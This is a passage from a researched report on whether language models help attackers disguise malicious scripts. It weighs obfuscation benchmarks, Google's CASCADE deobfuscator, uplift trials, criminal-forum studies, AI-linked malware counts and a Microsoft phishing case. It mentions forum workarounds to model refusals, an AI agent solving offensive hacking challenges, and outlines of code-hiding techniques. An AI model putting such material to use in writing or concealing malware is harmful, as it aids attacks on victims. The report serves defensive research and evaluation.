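| Two standard steps | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Three or more standard steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% |
| Logic specific to that script | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% |

GPT-5.6 Terra had the best overall result. It found 62.4% of the items, and 68.6% of what it reported was correct. The usual way to combine these is the F1 score:

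F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5.6 Terra scored 65.4 out of 100 on a measure based on precision (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items found). The best conventional program that searches for text resembling an address scored 22.4. The model did much better than simple searching, but almost a third of the items it reported were wrong.

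The length of the scripts also caused problems. The recent JavaScript samples averaged about 326,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable response for 56% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused the task, so the researchers excluded them from the results.

Attackers could hide addresses this well without language models. Of the 634 scripts, 383 date from 2015 to 2017, and these had the largest share of items that required following a script's own logic. Conventional obfuscation from a decade ago can still defeat the best models tested when they are only allowed to read the code.

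Neither study let the models run anything, while PowerPeeler recovered encrypted text because it ran the script. A defender can let a model run the decryption code in a sandbox. The results therefore show the limits of reading a script without running it, and defenders who combine a model with other tools could do much better.

### Finding flaws is a different task

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, from December 2025, tested whether models could find security flaws in ordinary programs after obfuscation, so it is not evidence about malware. Such flaws are usually accidental mistakes in legitimate code, and a malicious script may contain none. The programs were written in Solidity, C, C++ and Python, which attackers don't use in the same way as PowerShell or browser JavaScript.

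One study tested whether 15 models and two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, could find flaws in obfuscated programs. GPT-4o obfuscated the programs using 19 techniques, and a detection counted only if the model named the right type of flaw. The total number of detections changed little. Obfuscation hid some flaws that models had found before and exposed others they had missed, possibly because it removed misleading clues.

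DeepSeek-V3 found the flaw in 29% of the C++ programs in their original form and in 35% after GPT-4o removed spacing and other formatting. The most effective obfuscation technique replaced a program's normal steps with instructions for a custom interpreter. It reduced DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on the C++ programs from 24% to 5% and hid up to about 80% of the flaws previously detected in C and C++ programs. GPT-4o may also have changed what some of the programs do.

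Like the results with hidden addresses, the study suggests that models rely partly on surface features of code. But its detection rates can't be used to estimate how many malicious scripts a model would miss.

### A deobfuscator in use at Google

Google has deployed a system that uses a language model for only one part of deobfuscation. *CASCADE* describes how the system handles scripts from obfuscator.io, a tool that replaces readable text with calls to functions that retrieve and decode it. Gemini 2.5 Flash identifies those functions, the system runs them in an isolated environment, and conventional software puts the recovered text back into the script.

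Gemini never writes the deobfuscated code itself. Recovering one file can take hundreds of exact calculations, and a single mistake may change what the code does. When asked to deobfuscate a program that prints "world hello", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "hello world", although it had worked out the correct order in its reasoning.

The engineers tested the system on nearly 12,000 files, made by obfuscating about 3,000 ordinary scripts at four settings. Gemini answered for 99.28% of the files, and 99.56% of those answers were correct. At the strongest setting, it answered correctly for 96% of the files. The system then recovered an average of 945 pieces of text per file in 2.3 seconds.

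The paper also reports a 98.93% success rate for recovering text, but a run counted as a success if the program finished within 60 seconds without crashing, even if some of the recovered text was wrong.

Google uses the system to scan millions of files a day on its own platforms for malicious JavaScript. A conventional rule first picks out the files that appear to come from obfuscator.io, so Gemini examines only a small part of the total. This is good evidence that a model can help defenders at a realistic cost. But the system handles only one method from one obfuscator, and the paper does not report how much more malware Google catches with it.

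### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Better deobfuscation of conventional tools' output can make language models more useful to attackers. If Google can easily read scripts from obfuscator.io, attackers who keep using it do worse. A script that a language model has rewritten in a natural style need not contain the decoding functions that Google's system detects. The model's advantage over existing tools could therefore grow even if the model did not improve.

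Plain-text addresses look natural in a script, but the best models find about nine in ten of them. Hiding an address requires encoding it or assembling it from pieces, which may make the script look suspicious again. Attackers therefore face a trade-off between looking harmless and hiding details, and a better writing style does not remove it.

Defenders can also retrain classifiers on scripts rewritten by language models, as Unit 42 did, and share what they learn. Once a sandbox has revealed the server behind one script, mail providers and browser makers can block that server for all their users, including those who have never bought a security product. Blocking comes too late for the first victims, and attackers can move to another server.

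None of these studies tested malicious scripts rewritten by a language model against AMSI, a sandbox and an endpoint product, so it is still unknown whether behavioural detection stops such scripts as often as it stops scripts from an obfuscator.

Many victims have only static detection, or no protection at all. An invented example shows how much this could matter. An attacker targets 100 people with one working script each. A static scanner lets through 30% of the obfuscator's scripts and 60% of the model's, and behavioural detection stops 95% of the scripts that reach it.

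| Protection | People | Successful attacks with obfuscator | Successful attacks with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Static only | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Static and behavioural | 30 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100 | 35.45 | 50.9 |

The model adds about 15 successful attacks, nearly all against people who have only static detection. It adds none against the 20 people with no protection, because even an undisguised script would have worked on them.

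## Studies of people, skill and working methods

A language model that disguises scripts well might help some attackers much more than others, depending on what they can already do. Researchers have run trials in which people attempt cyber tasks with and without a model, and others have studied what members of criminal forums write about using one. None of the trials tested obfuscation, though some of the tasks require similar skills.

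### Which parts of the work a model can shorten

An attacker who relies on a disguised script has to do more than disguise it. The work has roughly six stages:

| Stage | What a language model could do | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a script | Write or adapt one | Ready-made scripts already circulate |
| Disguise it | Rewrite it in a natural style, or write a new obfuscator | Existing obfuscators take seconds |
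| Check that it works | Explain errors, or run the script and correct it | The attacker still needs somewhere to run it |
| Find out whether scanners detect it | Very little | Only the scanners can give the answer |
| Revise it | Produce another version quickly | Scanners seldom reveal what gave the script away |
| Deliver it | Write a convincing email | The attacker still needs accounts, servers and a victim who opens the file |

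Disguising the script is the stage where conventional tools leave the least time to save. Checking and revising take longer, and how long depends on the attacker's skill. If the attacker throws away scripts that fail, the average cost of a working one is:

time per working script = (time to make one + time to check it) ÷ share that work

Suppose an obfuscator makes scripts instantly and never breaks them, while a model takes a minute. Suppose also that a programmer can check a script in two minutes and a novice needs 20. These figures are invented, but in the Gothenburg thesis about 73% of outputs worked.

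| Minutes per working script | Obfuscator | Model, 73% work | Model, 95% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Novice | 20.0 | 28.8 | 22.1 |

An unreliable model adds almost nine minutes per script for the novice and about two for the programmer. A more reliable model removes most of the novice's disadvantage. The model is slower than the obfuscator in every case, so either attacker would use it only to get a better or longer-lasting disguise. This calculation assumes that the novice eventually finds the faults, which may not happen.

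### Three attackers

A novice who can run an obfuscator but cannot repair its output can already use a free website or a kit like SeroXen, so a model saves almost no time. The gain in skill could be larger, because the model could write a script that resembles ordinary code and explain failures in plain language. It might also produce more varied versions than a single tool with fixed rules, but the novice cannot tell whether they differ in anything a scanner looks for.

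An attacker who is a competent programmer can already combine free tools, find a fault by reading the code, and write a small private obfuscator that defenders have no samples of, all without a model. A model adds little to this attacker's skill but could save a good deal of time, since coding models are best at writing and testing small programs. It could also add variety, because a programmer who can produce a new obfuscator in an afternoon can replace the old one before scanners recognise its output.

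A group with private tools already has staff who maintain them and some means of testing the results. Its scripts may get past static detection so often that a model can hardly improve the rate. A model would probably help more by saving time on revising the tools, which fits the NCSC's early view that capable attackers would benefit most from help with malware. The group also has a reason to avoid commercial models, because their developers can see its requests and close its accounts. It could run an open model on its own machines instead, though the results would usually be somewhat worse.

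### Trials of people attempting cyberattacks

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial Meta ran while developing its Llama 3 models, in which 62 employees were asked to break into practice machines. Half were specialists in attacking systems, and the others had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot.

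The fixed order makes the results hard to interpret. People may have done better in the second hour because of what they learned in the first. But some sessions ran late and left participants short of time, and some people let the model finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete answers.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial by the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. RAND tested 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. The tasks formed three complete attacks on practice systems, covering networks, operating systems and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The participants were novices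 or "technical" people, and the study deliberately focused on attackers below expert level.

The table shows the change associated with having a model. The more skilled group was the attack specialists in Meta's study and the technical participants in RAND's.

| | Novices | More skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: phases of the attack completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Meta: time per phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
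| RAND: completion of the easiest attack | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| RAND: speed of those who finished | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

All four rows favour the novices, but the evidence is weak. Neither of Meta's groups completed a significantly different number of phases with the model, so chance could easily explain the changes. No novice finished every phase of either challenge. Aguirre and colleagues also describe their estimates for completing whole attacks as generally insignificant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

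A rough calculation shows how little a trial of this size can settle. Suppose that half of RAND's participants were novices, which would put about 39 in each group, and that around half of them completed the task. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/39 + 1/39)) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. A measured gain of 18 points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. The margin for comparing the novices' gain with the technical participants' gain is larger still, about 31 points, and the measured gap between those gains is only 13.

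The speed figures are also weak because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers in the two groups were no longer comparable.

Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

### What the trials imply for obfuscation

Neither trial tested obfuscation. Participants in Meta's trial surveyed a network, found a flaw, exploited it and gained greater control of the machine. Novices can already disguise a script with conventional tools such as obfuscation websites, but they have no similarly simple tool for that whole sequence. The trials therefore measured help with work that novices mostly could not do.

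Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack, and they suggest that it gave people the basic skills or motivation to get started. Obfuscation leaves less room for such a gain because starting is already easy. Models could still improve the quality of obfuscation, since rewriting a working script may suit them better than finding a way into an unfamiliar machine.

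RAND's results are also out of date for current systems. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results), using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person in charge gave simple instructions and occasionally dealt with a stalled process. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and a chatbot.

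This study did not test people, so it gives no estimate of how well novices would do with the agent, but it does make the earlier null results poor grounds for reassurance. Sperisen and colleagues argue that inexperienced attackers used to depend on code from better programmers and can now have an agent write it. That change matters less for obfuscation, because better programmers had already supplied the code cheaply. The practice systems had no active defenders, so the agent's success does not show that it could keep a script from being noticed.

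### Reading and repairing code

Another experiment tested how well people understand unfamiliar code, a skill attackers need when a rewritten script stops working. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. Each person examined two programs without running them and had a model's help with one, chosen at random. The researchers scored the written explanations out of eight and divided the score by the time taken.

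With a model, novices understood the programs about 98% faster by this measure, a statistically significant difference. Experts showed no significant change. Novices with a model did not differ significantly from experts, but groups of 24 are too small to show that the two groups were equally good.

The headline figure for the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper gives two different averages for their rate without a model, 0.04 and 0.06 points per minute. Their average with a model is 0.07. If the higher average without a model is right, the gain is well below a doubling.

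Basque and colleagues left traditional obfuscation out of their programs, but respondents to their preliminary survey of 153 practitioners reported that models became less effective on large, obfuscated or heavily mathematical code. A novice might therefore get useful help reading a script before disguising it, but much less help with the disguised version. Novices could find natural-looking rewrites easier to handle than an obfuscator's output, because the model can still explain the rewrites. The participants used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, so current models would probably help more.

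### Language models on criminal forums

What volunteers can do in trials may differ from what criminals choose to do. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. They selected 97,895 threads that matched a list of AI-related words and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added a sample that ran to July 2026.

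The members mainly used generative AI for tasks that had little to do with hacking: filling spam websites with text, running social media bots, writing e-books for sale and keeping up conversations in romance scams. Those who used models for programming mostly wanted help with ordinary tasks, often for a legitimate job or a hobby. One member had spent an hour trying ten ready-made scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. This task was harmless, but it shows that ready-made code can be less convenient than a list of available tools suggests.

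Members' complaints were mostly practical. Models refused requests, and from late 2024 known workarounds seldom worked for more than a week. Many members quickly hit usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts. Open models that members could run themselves were slower and less capable. Several members warned that people need some programming knowledge to find which part of the generated code has failed, or even to ask the model for the right fix. Others worried that relying on models would erode their own skills.

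Forum sellers had also advertised special models for crime. Hughes and colleagues found much excitement about these models but hardly any accounts of successful use. The apparent developers of one product conceded that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that buyers could find something as good or better elsewhere.

The forum discussions closest to script obfuscation are about crypters, tools that disguise a malware file so that scanners miss it. Some members used models when writing crypters. Most could already program, and most reported the same general improvement that any programmer might. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model making remote access trojans harder to detect. When one member posted instructions for adapting a crypter with a model's help, another replied that the result would be easy work for a malware analyst.

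The researchers also found no shift from existing tools to models. Ready-made scripts and methods still dominated the market. The researchers found no serious malware or tool for sale with a built-in language model, though sellers advertised a few trivial products as written with AI. The paper calls the "obfuscation of patterns" an important use of language models, but this refers to making bots and spam look like human activity, not to disguising scripts.

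Forum members adopted Claude widely for programming from January 2026, again mostly for general work. Newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. On the forums most focused on programming, many members claimed they could recognise AI-written code by its style. Nobody tested those claims, but if they are true, a model's rewrites may leave recognisable traces, as an obfuscator's fixed rules do.

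Older research on the forums had similar findings. Hughes and colleagues describe one study, of 160 threads, which found much interest in mainstream models and little success with specialised criminal ones. In another, from 2023, researchers traced 212 services selling unrestricted access to models back to only eight underlying systems.

The forums in the Cambridge study are open to anyone, so the study largely misses skilled groups that work in private. Members may also have moved their conversations to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues answer that real gains would normally produce guides, services and advertisements that reach the open forums. This argument is weaker for obfuscation than for spam, because defenders read the forums too and a published technique soon stops working. But a seller can advertise the result without revealing the method, as sellers of "fully undetectable"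 tools have done for years. The absence of credible claims of that kind is fair evidence that models had not transformed the open market by mid-2026, though it is weak evidence about what private groups had achieved.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

A common view is that models help novices most because experts already have the tools and knowledge. The direction of the trial results supports this view, as does the experiment on reading code. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) reports the largest effect, with every novice who had AI completing a task of building phishing materials, compared with 20% of those who had only the internet. It also reports that AI cut the time by 57%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of participants, since 20% could mean one person in five. Completing the materials also doesn't show that they would get past a scanner.

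The opposing view is that experts gain most because they can recognise and repair bad output. The forum discussions support this, as do results from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports the company's comparison of 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained considerably, while less-skilled teams did worse with agents. The company did not assign agents at random, so the weaker teams that used them may have differed from other weak teams from the start.

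The studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. A novice with a chatbot can learn enough to answer an easy first question, which an expert could already answer. In a long competition, a team has to notice when an agent is pursuing a bad idea, and experience helps with that. Novices may also become more skilled by using a model over time. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of 58 people doing defensive work, found signs of learning when participants went back to working without the model.

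Obfuscation kits already let novices disguise scripts well enough that most scanners missed them. The usual argument that language models help novices overlooks this because it assumes that only experts have good tools. Novices can gain much only where the kits fall short, such as in making scripts look natural to a human reader or replacing a kit that has stopped working.

The argument that language models help experts most is weakening for a different reason. It was strong when models often broke the code they rewrote and the user had to find the fault. Agents can now run code and correct many of their own mistakes, which most helps people who could not do so themselves. But an attacker still has to find out whether the obfuscated script evades the target's defences and decide what to change if it does not, and programmers and established groups still have an advantage in that work.

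## Counts of AI-linked malware

Trials and forum discussions are weak evidence of what attackers send to victims. Security companies collect malware on a large scale, and two have counted the files they could link to AI. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) concludes that AI changes how attackers write malware but does not help it evade detection. Arctic Wolf found that antivirus scanners had missed about 8,700 files with signs of AI use.

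### The two datasets

Unit 42 gathered 405 different files from VirusTotal, published research and its own analysis service. It then searched its telemetry (the records that security products send back from the machines and networks they protect) for those exact files. Twelve had appeared on customers' computers, and all twelve had raised alerts. About 15 to 20 had appeared in network traffic.

Most of the other files were not meant to be used on victims. The largest group was proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to demonstrate a technique. Some of it demanded that ransom be paid to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. Security teams had uploaded other files to test their defences. A third group was ordinary malware disguised as an AI product.

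Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories for files with traces of AI, using detection rules. The traces included tutorial-style comments, numbered lists of tasks, emojis and the citation markers that the Chinese model DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. The rules matched 22,331 files, and the researchers studied 92 scripts by hand. They could link only 1.4% of the files, about 310, to targeted attacks or known groups.

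| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 405 | 22,331 |
| Reason for inclusion | AI in the code, the delivery or the branding | Match with a rule for traces of AI |
| Where the researchers looked | Customers' computers and networks | Malware repositories |
| Period | Computers: December 2024 to June 2025; networks: June 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main result | 12 files on customers' computers, all with alerts | No detections by signature-based antivirus for 39% of files |
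| Conclusion | AI does not help malware evade detection | AI lets more people make malware, and faster |

### Why both findings can hold

Unit 42 counted files that reached protected computers, while Arctic Wolf counted files in repositories and checked them against signature-based antivirus, which recognises known malware. If both sets of results applied to the same 1,000 files, signature scanners would miss 390, about 30 would reach a protected computer, and a product that also watches behaviour could stop all 30.

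Arctic Wolf also concludes, much as Unit 42 does, that AI-assisted malware can still be detected by its behaviour. When Arctic Wolf ran some of its files in a laboratory, its endpoint product blocked most of them before they could start, and its other products flagged much of what the rest did. The company gives no exact rate.

Both companies sell the defences they recommend. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which makes the product that raised the twelve alerts. Arctic Wolf sells layered detection, so it benefits if customers think signatures are not enough. Each tested its own products, and neither reports an independent check. Some of their findings are a little more credible because they are less useful for selling products. Unit 42 found far less AI malware in real use than public repositories suggest, and Arctic Wolf found that some of its samples could not run.

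### How much the twelve samples show

Unit 42 published its report 14 months after its telemetry ended. Files that first appeared in those months could not be among the twelve, and the report does not give their number. If half of the 405 were that recent, the share found on customers' computers would be about 6% instead of 3%. Attackers have used AI-written scripts since the telemetry ended. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes one, a PowerShell script from an intrusion in June 2026.

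Searching for exact files also tends to lower the count. If an attacker sends each victim a different variant, the copy on VirusTotal will not match the copy on a customer's computer. The count would therefore miss attackers who used a model to produce many variants.

Even 3% is hard to interpret because Unit 42 did not check how many of 405 ordinary malware files from the same sources had reached its customers. That share might also have been small. In telemetry from the security company WatchGuard for the first half of 2026, almost 96% of the threats on customers' computers each appeared on only one machine, according to Libero's *I malware crescono del 2.065%* (2026), an Italian news report. If most malicious files are that rare, a search for any particular file will usually find nothing, whether or not AI was involved.

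The SecurityWeek headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* goes further than the data can support, because Unit 42 did not measure how often comparable malware written without AI succeeded or how long it took to develop.

The twelve files are also poor evidence about obfuscated scripts:

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 8 | Several research teams think a model wrote part of it | Compiled program |
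| Recipe Lister | 1 | Fake AI application | Installer with a JavaScript backdoor |
| Oyster | 1 | Unit 42 links this kind of delivery code to AI tools | Installer with a loader in AutoIt, a scripting language |
| Rhadamanthys | 1 | Earlier reports describe an AI-assisted chain of infection | Compiled program |
| Fake component of a Chinese security product | 1 | Arrived in campaigns that used AI brands as bait | Compiled program |

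Only two of the files had a script as a main component, and Unit 42 does not report that a language model obfuscated either one. The fake security component is linked to AI only through its bait, so its detection is not evidence of how well AI-written or AI-obfuscated code evades detection.

Recipe Lister, which posed as an app for finding recipes, was by far the most common of the twelve. It appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts. Static detection missed it at first because it had a valid digital signature, which is a conventional trick. Unit 42's products then marked the file as suspicious because the signer was unusual and the contents looked compressed or encrypted, and they blocked it after running it in a sandbox.

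### FunkSec and the limits of twelve alerts

FunkSec is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Kaspersky, another security company, also links it to AI-assisted development, according to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026). The text of Unit 42's report mentions seven variants, but its table lists eight FunkSec files. The table is probably right, since the other four families have one file each and the total is twelve.

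The developer compiled the variants within six days in January 2025, under several project names. Unit 42 considers this pace a sign that a language model helped, but it is a weak sign because a programmer can make a small change, rename a project and compile it again in minutes. The other research on FunkSec better supports the claim that a model wrote some of the code. None of this shows that the variants differed in ways that made them harder to detect.

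The small number of files also limits what the alerts can prove. If a product missed 22% of all AI-linked malware, it would still catch twelve out of twelve about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

This assumes that each file was an independent test. The FunkSec variants shared most of their code, so a product that detected one would probably detect the rest. If we count each of the five families once, a product that missed 45% of families would also have about a 5% chance of detecting all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Unit 42's products may be far better than that, but the twelve alerts are not enough to show it.

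The collection is also limited to files that somebody had already noticed, so it probably excludes AI-obfuscated scripts that no scanner, researcher or victim had recognised. Unit 42 sees only what its own sensors record on the computers of customers who pay for behavioural detection. Its results are reasonable evidence that these customers had little to fear from known AI-linked malware in early 2025, but they do not show how much risk it posed to people with only a static scanner.

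### How much the 39% shows

Arctic Wolf's main figure, 39%, makes AI-written malware look unusually good at evading detection without showing that it is, because there is no matched group of new malware that people wrote without AI. Signature-based antivirus is bad at recognising any new file. About 80% of the files from BatCloak, an existing obfuscation tool, had no detections. The collections differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but existing tools can clearly reach 39%.

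Arctic Wolf offers two explanations for the missed files, "active evasion or novel construction", and only the first would include obfuscation. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, the laboratory study that ran model-written scripts beside real ones, gives a reason to take the second seriously. It found that the generated scripts often differed considerably in their text from the real malware they were modelled on but did the same harm. A signature for the old script could therefore miss the new one even though nobody had tried to disguise it. This would help attackers evade detection, but they could also do it by writing a new script by hand.

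Some of the undetected files may have been harmless. Arctic Wolf took its files from malware repositories but does not report how many it confirmed as malicious. About 7% matched a rule for access keys to AI services, which ordinary programs can contain by mistake. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a similar search of VirusTotal by the security company SentinelOne, which found more than 7,000 files with embedded keys. Most of these were leaks that were not malicious, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

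Suppose that a fifth of Arctic Wolf's files were harmless and that no scanner had flagged them. The share of malicious files that scanners missed would then be

(39 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) ≈ 24%

The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower. Files that could not run cause a similar error, and Arctic Wolf does not report separate detection rates for working and broken files.

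### Did AI bring in new malware authors?

Arctic Wolf concludes more broadly that AI has enlarged the pool of people who can make malware. Only 1.4% of the files were linked to known groups, which fits this conclusion but does not show that beginners made the rest. Researchers often cannot identify who wrote conventional malware either. The study also counted files rather than people, and one author can upload dozens of versions.

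Arctic Wolf describes a surge in AI-assisted malware after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Its monthly figures rise from 155 submissions in February to 1,441 in March, but there are none from before February for comparison, which makes the timing less informative. From March 2025 to February 2026, the monthly figure ranged from 1,321 to 2,454 and ended lower than it began, although models improved a great deal over that year. The company warns that the monthly figures are incomplete.

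AI-written malware would probably become more common even if AI gave attackers no special advantage. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined code changes in 1,000 leading GitHub projects and found that AI already wrote a substantial share of new code. Malware writers have the same reasons as other programmers to use AI, so a rising count may mostly reflect its wider use in programming.

The scripts that Arctic Wolf's researchers read by hand are better evidence for its conclusion. Some contained obvious mistakes that an experienced programmer would have been unlikely to leave in. Several Python scripts tried to load Mimikatz, a program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. No such library exists, so the scripts stopped before doing anything malicious. A self-described rootkit (malware that hides its presence deep in a system) could spread to other computers, but bugs stopped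 all its rootkit functions from working.

Arctic Wolf interprets the broken files as trial and error, in which beginners ask a model for malware, see it fail and try again. That is plausible, and the files show that at least some people were attempting things beyond their skill. But to establish that beginners were learning, researchers would have to follow the same author from broken versions to working ones.

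The study's best evidence of steady improvement comes from a more capable team, whose password-stealing program NyxStealer is sold to other criminals and went through six generations. Arctic Wolf found signs of AI-generated structure in the code, but it attributes the later refinements to people who understood how to run an attack. The company also writes that established groups use AI to alter their malware to evade detection and to produce variants quickly "without increasing detection risk". This is close to the claim that language models improve obfuscation, but Arctic Wolf gives no measurements of the time saved or of detection before and after.

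Its list of 14 malware families includes one described as obfuscated, a batch-file loader. The column for AI's role lists "third-party obfuscation tooling" for this loader. The loader's developers may have used a model to write some of the code, but they apparently used an existing tool to obfuscate it. One family is too few to generalise from, though it fits the idea that attackers who can use both models and obfuscators will keep using obfuscators.

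### Obfuscation can hide the signs of AI

Arctic Wolf's rules work best on scripts that nobody has cleaned up. Rules for emojis in batch files and other scripts accounted for 30% of its matches, and a more general emoji rule for another 9%. Obfuscators and minifiers routinely remove comments, which contain many of the features these rules match. The count may therefore miss a script that an attacker gets from a model and then runs through a free obfuscator.

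Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) interviews Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. She uses emojis and uniform comments to recognise AI-written scripts, but finds authorship harder to judge once the code is obfuscated. When she meets an unfamiliar obfuscation technique, she often cannot easily tell whether its author had help from AI. This makes AI-obfuscated scripts hard to count, because the obfuscation may contain no sign of who or what produced it.

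An invented example shows how this could distort the results. Attackers use AI to write 1,000 malicious scripts, then obfuscate half of them. The rules recognise 60% of the plain scripts and 5% of the obfuscated ones. Antivirus misses 30% of the plain scripts and 80% of the obfuscated ones, whether or not the rules recognise them.

| | All scripts | Missed by antivirus | Recognised as AI-written | Recognised and missed by antivirus |
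|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 500 | 150 | 300 | 90 |
| Obfuscated | 500 | 400 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 325 | 110 (34%) |

The researchers would report that antivirus missed 34% of AI-written scripts when it actually missed 55%, and that attackers had obfuscated fewer than 8% of them when the true share was half. This bias could make Arctic Wolf's 39% too low, while harmless and broken files could make it too high, and its published data do not show which error is larger. Skilled groups are also probably underrepresented among the files, because they are more likely to clean up their code.

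Better methods of recognising AI-written code may reduce the problem. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, had 20 language models write 50,000 harmless programs and trained classifiers to tell which model had written each one. The best classifier was right 95.8% of the time when choosing among five OpenAI models, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 90.0% after a tool had shortened the names in the code, and 89.9% on programs the researchers had obfuscated and then partly restored. The classifiers apparently relied on the structure of the code and on how values move through it, which simple renaming does not change.

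Those results do not apply directly to malware. Tihanyi and colleagues report that obfuscation lowered accuracy but give no figure for code that was still obfuscated. They compared models with one another, not with human programmers. They also did not test a script that a person wrote and a model rewrote, which is the most important case for obfuscation. Such a script may keep much of its author's structure while the names and comments come from the model.

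### What a useful count would need

To measure how much language models add to existing obfuscation tools, researchers would need to know how each script was obfuscated. They could then compare working scripts obfuscated by models with those obfuscated by existing tools, but would have to match the two groups by type of malware, date and scripting language. Scanning both groups again later would show how long the scripts continue to evade detection. Researchers would also need scripts from investigations of successful attacks, because collections based on alerts leave out the scripts that evaded detection best.

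Such a study would not have to be large. Suppose scanners miss 40% of the obfuscator's scripts and 50% of the model's. A standard formula gives the number of scripts that each group needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

About 770 scripts of known origin would therefore be more useful for this purpose than Arctic Wolf's 22,331. However, a script's origin is hard to establish. Researchers could learn it from an attacker's seized computer or a model provider's records, but seldom from the script alone.

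Newer counts do not meet these conditions. Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 92,000 attacks between January and early May in which malware or unwanted software posed as a popular AI service, but this measures only the use of AI brands as bait. WatchGuard's telemetry is more relevant to variants. It shows a 2,065% rise in malware that the company had never seen before on customers' computers. According to Libero, WatchGuard names AI tools as one possible cause, along with automation and ready-made kits for hire. WatchGuard does not separate their effects, and the last two can produce new variants without a language model.

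CAIRN, a tool that Cisco's research group Talos released in September 2026, is more careful about what counts as AI malware. It sorts files into three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). The lowest tier requires only some AI-related text, the middle tier requires signs that the AI component works, and the highest is for confirmed malware families. This would separate a file that merely mentions ChatGPT from one that depends on a model. But CAIRN searches for malware that contains instructions for a model or contacts one while running, and a script that an attacker obfuscated with a model beforehand need not do either.

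*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* comes closest to a matched comparison because it pairs each script known to come from a model with a real sample. The scripts were newly generated malware, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of obfuscation. A direct test would add two versions of the same real samples, one disguised with a conventional obfuscator and the other rewritten by a model.

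## Case reports from attacks and from model providers

Security companies and model developers have published accounts of individual attacks in which a language model seems to have helped disguise the code. They include details that counts of malware leave out, such as how the attacker hid the code and what stopped the attack. The case closest to script obfuscation is a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected on 18 August 2025.

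### Business words in an image file

The attackers took over a small business's email account and used it to send messages that appeared to share a PDF. According to Microsoft, the attachment was actually an SVG image file like those in the Colombian campaign. Opening it sent the victim's browser to a page with a CAPTCHA. Microsoft blocked the campaign at that point, so its analysts did not see the fake login page they believe came next.

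The attackers disguised the code in two ways. They began the file with a business dashboard that had bars and month labels but was invisible on screen, so that anyone glancing at the code would take the file for a chart. They also stored the malicious instructions as a long series of business words, such as "revenue" and "risk", which a script in the file converted back into code.

Microsoft's analysts had not seen this method before and suspected that a model had helped. They put the question to Security Copilot, the company's own AI assistant for security staff, which judged it highly likely and gave five reasons:

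- long descriptive names with random characters at the end
- an over-engineered structure with many similar blocks
- wordy comments in formal business language
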